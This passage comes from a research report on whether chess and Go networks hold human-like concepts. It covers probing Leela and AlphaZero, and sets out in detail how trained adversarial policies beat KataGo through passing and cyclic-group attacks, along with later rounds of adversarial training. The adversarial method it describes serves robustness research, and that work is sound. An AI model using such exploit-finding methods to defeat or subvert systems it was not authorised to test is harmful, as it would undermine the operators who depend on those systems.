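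They repeated this on about 22,500 puzzles. Copying the square of the player's second move, at layer 10, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square reduced them by only 0.55. The researchers also found a single number, in a part of the network that passes information between squares, that seemed to carry information about the later move back to the earlier one. Setting it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy.

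Like human players, Leela's network looks ahead, at least in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced information up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

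Even information that the network uses may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner's tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead.

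Of the lost solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Using Stockfish 8's concepts again, Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

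Leela's network finds the winning sacrifice but then gives too much weight to safety. This is a difference in weighting inside a single network, and ordinary human concepts describe it well. It is also a mistake by the standard used to train the network, because the network is trained to imitate Leela's search, which puts 93% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles.

### Whether the concept has the same boundary

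Probe scores are averages, so they hide rare differences between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones. If AlphaZero's version of a yes-or-no concept differed from the human version in one position in a thousand, a probe that read AlphaZero's version perfectly would make 30 mistakes on the 30,000 test positions and score 0.998. With a more typical concept, a probe might make 1,500 mistakes for other reasons, and nobody would notice the 30. The test positions also come from human games, so they leave out positions that people never reach. Strong Go programs turned out to have a gap of this kind with cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring.

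One way to look for such gaps is to test the probes on unfamiliar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS Creative AI track, 2025), using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. The rules and strategic ideas carry over, but memorised openings are useless. Their model has 270 million parameters and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search.

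They trained probes for six strategic concepts on positions from a standard test set. They then tried the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. The most accurate of their three kinds of probe gave these results:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
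| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Across all three kinds of probe, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, less than the 10–20% stated in the paper's text. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract grasp of the concepts. They may be right, but the probes could also be at fault. A probe fitted to standard positions may rely on features that happen to accompany a knight outpost there, even if the model recognises outposts anywhere. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better overall, but they had very few training examples. The model also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, closer to amateur level. Its grasp of the concepts may weaken along with its play, in which case the drop would be little evidence of how a superhuman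 player sees the game.

The paper's other main result is that probes were less accurate in deeper layers. They were typically 70–85% accurate at layers 2 and 5 of the model's 18, but only 50–65% accurate at layer 15, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Their evidence fits that description, but it fits the explanations for AlphaZero's falling scores equally well: the last layers have to produce a move, and a model can discard a concept such as "knight outpost" once it has used it. In AlphaZero, the scores for most concepts level off with depth, and only some fall.

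Comparing layers is also complicated because a network may not always do the same work in the same layer. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a model that imitates human players and takes the desired playing strength as an input. He raised that input from 700 to 2500 Elo, roughly from beginner to master, without changing the network's weights. For knight forks that attack both king and queen, the average depth of the computation moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A researcher who probes only one layer could mistake this kind of shift for a change in the concept itself.

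### What else is there

Because testing for 209 human concepts can't reveal a concept missing from that list, McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down without labels. They split each layer into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all, and tried to work out what each one meant. Some were easy to interpret. One showed where pieces could move along diagonals, and another showed how many enemy pieces could reach each square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. Since the probe scores had levelled off before those layers, the researchers concluded that the later layers either choose moves or compute things outside the list of human concepts.

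Researchers now have better tools for finding human concepts inside chess models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes how sparse methods can separate activations that mix many meanings into features with one meaning each. *Chessformer* (2026) applied one of these methods to Maia-3 and found that many features matched familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, and responded most strongly on the squares involved. However, Maia-3 learned from human games, so the objection that the concepts came from the data fully applies.

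Kramnik came away from the AlphaZero study with the impression that some patterns are meaningful to AlphaZero but "make little sense for humans". He told Doggers that, given AlphaZero's strength, players might be missing something important. The probes could neither confirm nor refute this. Schut and colleagues made the same complaint in the journal version of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, arguing that studying a machine through human concepts limits what anyone can discover. They began their own search for unknown concepts for this reason.

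## 2022–2023: Superhuman Go programs lose to a weak opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), a team from the research organisation FAR AI and several universities, looked for the kind of rare failure that probe scores can miss. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this second program won nearly every game, even though it plays so badly that a novice can beat it. It won because KataGo misjudged whether one unusual kind of group was safe.

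### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty points of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins, counting both stones and the empty points they surround.

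An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. Suppose White has surrounded a black group and filled all its outside liberties. If the group has a single one-point eye, White can play there to fill its last liberty and capture it. If it has two separate eyes, White can't fill both in one move, and a white stone in either eye would have no liberties. The group is therefore permanently safe, or alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board because the opponent can capture them whenever necessary.

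A dead group can come back to life if the stones around it are captured first. For example, a dead white group with six liberties might sit inside a black group that has four liberties and no eyes, with more white stones around the outside. If the two groups share no liberties and White moves first, White needs four moves to capture the black group. Black gets only three moves in between, which leaves the inner white group with three liberties, so White wins the race. To judge a surrounded group, a player checks whether it can make two eyes or connect to a living group, and otherwise counts liberties to see who would win the race.

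### Training a program to beat one opponent

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, works much like AlphaZero. The team estimated that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, and that with search it surpasses the best humans beyond about 128 visits per move.

An adversarial policy is a player trained to exploit one particular opponent's errors. To produce one, Wang and his co-workers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a much smaller network in games against it. The new network started with random parameters and learned only from its own turns. The team could get KataGo's output for any position, but did not use its parameters.

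AlphaZero's search uses one network to predict both players' moves. The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. At the adversary's turns, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α·π(c)·√(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)),

where V̄(c) is the average value found so far after the move, π(c) is the probability the adversary's network gives it, S and S(c) are roughly the numbers of visits to the current position and to the move, and α sets how much to explore. At KataGo's turns, the search draws a move from KataGo's policy output. A move that any sensible player would refute can therefore come out best, provided that KataGo's network is unlikely to refute it.

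The adversary would have learned slowly if it lost every game, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, the team switched to a stronger version. Once it reached the final version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### The passing attack

The first successful adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, places a few stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo then passes too, which ends the game.

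Two human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and that KataGo has won. But these games used an automatic scoring rule, which removes stones only if they would die even when the opponent stopped defending. The stray stones therefore stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. As a result, KataGo gets no credit for most of its territory, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner.

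Passing was a real mistake, because KataGo had trained under the same rule and the team had switched off the optional features that make it pass as people do. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 test games and lost all 247. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The passing attack is weak evidence that KataGo's concepts diverge from human ones. KataGo agrees with human players about who controls the board, and its mistake concerns how the formal scoring rules count a few hopeless stones. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that some Go players doubted it was a real exploit. The attack was also easy to stop. The adversary could no longer win once KataGo had 32 visits per move. When the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too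 early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

This defended version was about as strong as the original. The team then trained a new adversary against it, and that adversary found a different weakness.

### A cyclic game

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage.

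At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it, and by normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary mostly played close to the edges, which left the centre to KataGo.

At move 74, the adversary started to use its dead stones in an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounded the black stones that were surrounding its small group. By then those black stones formed a closed ring, called a cyclic group, with white stones both inside and outside it.

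KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thought the saving moves would be trivial for a human of KataGo's usual strength, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings wildly before it collapses. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme, which suggests that even a much smaller network can learn to judge these positions to some extent.

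KataGo's occasional wins don't show that it recognised the danger. The expert studied ten of them, and in each KataGo had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, but its moves also made sense as a routine way to finish a game it was winning easily.

### How often the attack works

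| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, defended against the passing attack | No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| KataGo, defended | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| KataGo, original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| KataGo, original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| KataGo, original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 6.1% of 132 |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 3.5% of 142 |

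The adversary used 600 visits per move against KataGo, and more visits did not help it. Its win rates against KataGo at one million and ten million visits per move are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. It won 36 of the 50 games at ten million visits, so its true win rate there could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Much of that went to KataGo's own search in the later games, and an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The games tend to be lopsided because the adversary either captures the ring or loses almost everything. In the sample games at ten million visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

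The adversary also won some games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two separate programs that learned by self-play. It had never trained against either, and its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Its win rates were low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and others at DeepMind used a similar method to beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games at 800 visits. But that copy may not have been superhuman, and Gleave and colleagues regard the exploit as different from the adversary's.

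The cyclic attack works better on some versions of KataGo than on others. It beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but worked poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. The expert doubted that the early version understood the danger any better. When it was far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. In a separate test, the team trained one adversary against the final version and another against the quarter-trained version. Each adversary did better against the version it had trained against, so details of an attack can depend on how a particular network plays.

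The adversary's training history suggests that the problem extends beyond rings. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups that had few liberties, most of which did not form rings. Rings became its main target at about 270 million steps. It started to win reliably against KataGo with search only as training approached 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps further ahead of the capture.

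### People can learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games, then used the strategy without a computer's help. According to the Financial Times, he ranks one level below the top amateur grade. He first places a small group of stones where the program will encircle it, then surrounds the encircling stones and makes their capture certain before the program defends them. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

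Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on KGS, an online Go server. According to the team's page *Human games*, he still captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then let the same program start games with three, five and nine extra stones on the board, and won each time. A professional given nine extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the attack against more programs, including Fine Art and Sai.

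These wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or a peculiarity of one network. They also suggest that the adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understate those programs' vulnerability, since the adversary had learned habits suited to KataGo.

### Why ordinary weakness does not explain the losses

Players usually lose to opponents who are better at the game. The Elo rating system assumes this when it gives each player a single number. A player who wins a proportion p of games against an opponent should be rated

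400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points higher. A win rate of 95.7% would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo. The team estimated that KataGo rates about 4,500 with only 512 visits, while the best human was at 3,845. The adversary should therefore rate above 5,000 and beat every human easily.

When the team let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month, it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice himself, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Giving each player a single skill rating can't explain this cycle, so KataGo's losses must come from something more specific than a general lack of skill.

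A weakness need not involve a concept. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a picture because of faint added noise that may mean nothing to a person. But people can describe what goes wrong in the cyclic attack. KataGo judges most groups well enough to beat professionals, but it treats a doomed ring as safe. It therefore appears to have what this report calls a near-match concept of a living group. However, the team did not probe for that concept, so the fault may lie in something the judgement depends on, such as the count of liberties, as Wu suspects.

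The failure also shows why near-matches are hard to find. Professionals and enthusiasts had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so years of expert use had tested the program mostly on ordinary positions.

The result fits poorly with Olah's curve, which associates confused concepts with weak models. One reply is that KataGo is not really superhuman, a view that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes because strong human players can now beat the best programs. But if a program can be far above human level in almost every game and below it for one type of group, its overall strength is a poor guide to which of its concepts people can trust. This also weakens the argument for postponement, since KataGo can only play Go.

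A supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis has an easier reply, because the hypothesis predicts only that AIs and humans will have approximately the same concepts, and KataGo's judgement of groups agrees with ours almost everywhere. However, an opponent who knows about the exception can produce it in nearly every game.

### Why more search did not remove the problem

With unlimited search, a program could follow every possible line to the end of the game and would not need to judge groups of stones. Extra search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

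KataGo's search is supposed to correct its network's mistakes, but it also depends on that network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, lines in which KataGo neglects the ring look like wins until the search reaches the capture. With ten plausible moves at each turn, an exhaustive search nine moves deep would cover 10⁹ sequences. KataGo's search skips most of them, using the faulty network to choose which ones. A human player can count the ring's liberties and see that it has no eyes, without reading every sequence.

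With more search, KataGo might win more often because its judgement improves or simply because it builds fewer rings. To test its judgement, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

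Those games came from an earlier adversary, whose training opponents had used at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. The expert compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the earlier adversary's wins at lower search. On average, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came 8.4 moves beforehand in the first set and 6.4 in the second. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and had it search them with one billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

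KataGo has similar trouble with a position the team built by hand, in which Black has several separate groups and a simple way to win. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. A person can follow this rule without looking ahead. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because one mistake anywhere in a long sequence loses the game.

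### What changes inside the network

The team also compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The ring was closed in one position and broken or incomplete in the other. The change did not affect the best moves or the status of any group, and it altered the score by at most one point. A human player would treat the two positions as practically identical. In two of the three pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

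Each main layer of KataGo's network has 256 grids of activations, called channels, with one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and the same channels stood out in all three pairs. The difference was fainter in the pair where the ring was alive and treating it as safe was correct. As a check, the team made a similar small change in a position whose ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

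The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on some cyclic positions, which makes it more likely that these channels are connected with the misjudgement. But the two versions began to diverge clearly at around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues caution that the error may not start at layer 26.

The comparison covers only a handful of positions, and it is correlational. The channels could register that a ring is closed without causing KataGo to overrate it. To test for a cause, the team would need to copy these channels from the broken-ring position into the closed-ring one and see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. Jenner and colleagues did this with single squares in Leela's chess network.

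## 2023–2026: What the Go programs fail to represent, and attempts to repair it

### Wu's hypothesis

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, thinks its network counts a group's liberties with a local rule, built up from each stone and its neighbours, and that this rule fails when the group forms a ring. He proposed this in 2023 in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right.

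KataGo's network at the time was convolutional. As Wu describes it, each layer updates a point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels one point per layer. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to relay partial counts from stone to stone. If a count of three reaches a stone from the east and the stone has a free point to its north, the network adds that liberty and passes four on to the west.

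This relay gives roughly the right answer on a straight or branching group because the count from each stone can reach any other stone by only one route. In a ring, the count for one liberty can arrive from both sides, and a partial count can circle the ring repeatedly. The network would then greatly overcount the ring's liberties, and KataGo would leave the ring undefended.

To avoid the error, the network would have to track which stones each partial count already includes. Wu doubts that ordinary training would teach the network to do this, because he estimates that large rings in any danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

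### Two ways to count liberties

A later comment in the same LessWrong discussion defines the two rival counts more exactly. The true count is the number of empty points next to the group, with each point counted once. The alternative is a sum that starts at one stone, adds the empty points next to it, then does the same for each neighbouring stone of the same colour, and so on through the group. It never goes directly back to the stone it just left, but it keeps no record of the stones it visited earlier.

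In the diagrams below, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and + is an empty point.

```
Row of three            Ring of eight

  O O O                   O O O
+ X X X +               O X X X O
  O O O                 O X + X +
                        O X X X O
                          O O O
```

The row has two liberties, one at each end. The stone-by-stone sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the counts agree.

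The ring also has two liberties, the centre and the one free point outside. But four of its eight stones touch the centre, so the sum counts the centre four times and, with the outside point, reaches 5 after one lap. The sum doesn't track which stones it has already counted, so it rises to 10 after two laps and 15 after three, and never stops. The rule in the comment also subtracts a penalty when an empty point touches the group on several sides. Even if the penalty removed all the extra counting of the centre, each lap would still add 2.

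The example illustrates Wu's hypothesis, which concerns rings too large for a few layers to cover. Wu expects KataGo to handle a ring as small as this one, because a few layers can cover it and rings around a one-point eye are extremely common. Nobody has recovered this algorithm from KataGo's network. A real network also has a fixed number of layers, so its count would eventually have to stop.

Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connected points without recording which ones it has visited. Such code is shorter, uses less memory and works correctly unless the network contains a loop.

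### Evidence for the local rule

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. When he cut the ring at one point but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged the position. This happened whether most of the ring's liberties were outside the ring or between it and the inner group.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had objected that liberty counting could not fully explain the failures, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu thought this supported his view that the ring must be the cause, since KataGo copes with interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a similar program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings.

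The edits are good evidence that closing the ring triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the error is in the liberty count. A network could instead overrate rings because it treats a large enclosed area as a likely source of eyes, and cutting the ring would correct that error too. A linear probe could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would fit the probe to liberty counts on ordinary groups, then test it on large rings. If Wu is right, the probe should overestimate the liberties of a closed ring and give the correct number once the ring is cut. In the 2023 discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network mentioned that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

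### KataGo's training on rings

In December 2022, Wu's project began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions that already contained rings. As online players found other kinds of ring, the project added them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, the network's evaluations of many rings had changed dramatically and were still improving. Wu took this as further evidence that rings had been too rare in the earlier training games.

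*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had described two ways such a repair might turn out. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that a little extra training could fix. Or it might have so many separate errors that somebody could always train another adversary, which would be much more worrying.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). With this repair, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after the team trained the adversary further against the repaired program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

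The win rate depends on how much KataGo searches. In the first row of the table below, KataGo faces the original adversary. In each of the other rows, it faces an adversary that the researchers retrained to beat that version of KataGo.

| KataGo version | Training on rings | Adversary's wins, KataGo at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, KataGo at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
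| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The adversaries differ in strength, so the rising figures in the last three rows don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The adversary in the last row also did better than its predecessor against the December version, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate against the May 2024 version was still climbing when the researchers stopped training it to save money, so 56% is a lower bound.

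Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". This is a narrower claim than saying the programs lack the concept of a group. A program without that concept could hardly beat professionals, and Wu's edits show that KataGo judges nearly the same stones correctly once the ring is open. KataGo also quickly learned to save the kinds of ring it studied in extra training, which is further evidence that it wasn't missing the concept. But it seems not to have replaced its faulty rule with the general one, because the adversary that beat the May 2024 version won by making the rings bigger and more oblong.

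Some of the training seems to have carried over. The adversary that beat the December version built nearly the same shape inside its rings every time, and the team suspects that KataGo's training had left the adversary fewer ways to win. In February 2024 Wu's project added examples from that adversary to the training. KataGo learned to resist them faster than it had the original attack, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%.

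Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, found the same mixture when he tried the new ones by hand. According to the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, he beat the December version at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. In several of those, KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo correctly gave up the tail, since saving it would have lost the whole group. Its next move was its last chance to save the ring, by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. The attack with bigger rings was easier to carry out, and Pelrine won with it on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

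### A failure without rings

The team also trained an adversary that beat the December version without using rings, winning 91% of games at 512 visits. They call its strategy the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

The trick depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a second stone to one that the adversary can capture, and the adversary takes both. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra move to give a dead group its second eye, which brings the group back to life.

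KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the repetition rule makes illegal, so the information was available. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. Similar shapes in ordinary games are nearly always harmless, and his best guess is that the network has learned to treat them as harmless everywhere.

This looks like another near-match concept, this time about when a player can recapture, and it suggests that KataGo's rare errors come from more than one bug. But this mistake was much easier to fix. It is only two or three moves deep, so more search usually catches it, and after KataGo trained on examples, the adversary lost all 200 test games. Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo used a single visit per move, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits.

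### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had devoted well under 1% of its training games to rings because they did not want to weaken its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were willing to sacrifice some strength. Starting from the June 2022 version, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the original adversary, then retrained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. They completed nine rounds of this cycle.

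In the 2023 discussion, one commenter had imagined such a contest with a network that could not recognize rings at all. The network would learn to guard against rings in the top left corner, and the adversary would switch to the top right. The network would then learn to guard against those but lose its earlier defense, and this would repeat around the board indefinitely.

Each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against. However, each retrained adversary then attacked another variety of ring. The last one won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took, in total, about a quarter of the computing power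 used to train the final KataGo.

The varieties differ in the size and position of the ring, but mainly in the stones inside it. The final adversary tended to form a minimal inner group. People find these differences subtle and the positions equally easy to defend. The inner group has few liberties, so an amateur can nearly always win by capturing it before the ring runs out of liberties.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the final KataGo. They started it from an early copy of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them anyway. With less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won nearly every game against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to exploit. However, the final KataGo was weaker than the original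 when the two played each other. At 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of the games, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

The nine rounds suggest that KataGo lacks the general rule for rings. It had rules for many particular rings and kept them. It also handled new rings better when it had more time to search, since search can make up for a poor first judgement.

The result also suggests that a shortage of rings doesn't fully explain KataGo's weakness. Rings appeared in a large share of its games here, and it still didn't learn to judge them in general. But every batch came from one adversary that favoured one shape, so the rings varied little. Wu points out that a ring may be large or small and have a big eye, a small eye or none, that the inner group may be alive, dead or undecided, and that any of the groups may be racing to capture another. Self-play covers the equivalent fights between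 ordinary groups fairly well, but too little of that experience seems to carry over to rings.

Tseng and colleagues think enough variety in training might solve the problem. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or training against a population of different opponents instead of a single copy of the same program.

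They had also expected it to be easy to make a Go program robust, since the legal moves are limited and good defence does not conflict with good play. The rules also determine who won each training game, whereas someone trying to repair a program's concept of harm would not have such correct answers to train on.

### A network without convolutions

If convolution forces KataGo to use a local rule, a different type of network might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch through self-play, using a vision transformer. In this type of network, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point within a single layer. The program used the same kind of search as KataGo.

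According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the program won two of three games against professionals and was about as strong as the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring. The program misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

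This counts strongly against convolution as the cause. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result doesn't rule out a local rule, though, since a transformer that can use the whole board may still learn to count from neighbour to neighbour if that is simpler and almost always works. The other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of rings in self-play, now looks more important. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions.

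The test is limited because the transformer was trained with the equivalent of only 563 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 21,681 for the June 2022 KataGo. Its adversary had more than four times as much as the transformer, though most of that came from earlier training against KataGo. The team doesn't rule out that a larger transformer with more training would do better. They cite a separate group, which found that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers was more resistant to rings but still vulnerable.

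### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. The first in a series of larger networks came out in May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues did not test that series. In April 2026 the project adopted an even larger network, built by outside contributors. KataGo's training site listed more than 95 million training games by that summer, and by early August the project had also released a design based on transformers. In its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games, says the new network misreads complicated fights less often.

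Neither KataGo's news about its networks nor AI Sensei's announcement mentions rings, so it is unclear from them whether the weakness remains. The switch to transformers gives little reason to think it is fixed, because the earlier transformer had the same weakness. More varied rings in the training data would be a better reason to think so.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided heavy fighting, and by computer analysis his chance of winning never fell below 95%. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, but Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. In the 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers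 behind the ring attack reported that a player on the video site Bilibili appeared to have carried it out by hand against several versions of KataGo, even though KataGo had a nine-stone handicap in its favor. If so, knowing how to exploit the weakness gave a player a far larger advantage than KataGo's lead in ordinary skill over the best human.

### The dispute over natural abstractions

Liberties and living groups are among the first concepts a Go player learns, and the game doesn't have many concepts. If any concepts are natural for a Go program, these should be. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* therefore counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

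One reader of the post made the argument more precise. If natural abstractions work like attractors, a learner that gets close to one is drawn the rest of the way, so no capable learner should settle on a concept only slightly different from "liberty". KataGo appears to have done so, and the small difference was enough for a weak player to beat it.

The best reply is that training rewards the network very little for using the true count instead of the stone-by-stone sum. Wentworth's abstractions are summaries that help predict distant events, and the two counts predict the outcomes of fights almost equally well because they agree in more than 99.9% of self-play positions. The network may therefore learn whichever is easier to compute. On this account, a gap in the data produced a concept that nearly matches the true count, so those who blame the data and those who blame the concept can both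 be right.

The reply preserves the hypothesis as Wentworth stated it, but makes the concepts depend on which situations a learner encounters. People rarely encounter rings either, but they learn liberties from a definition (the empty points next to a group) that covers rings without any practice. KataGo's network instead learned which groups live from the results of games.

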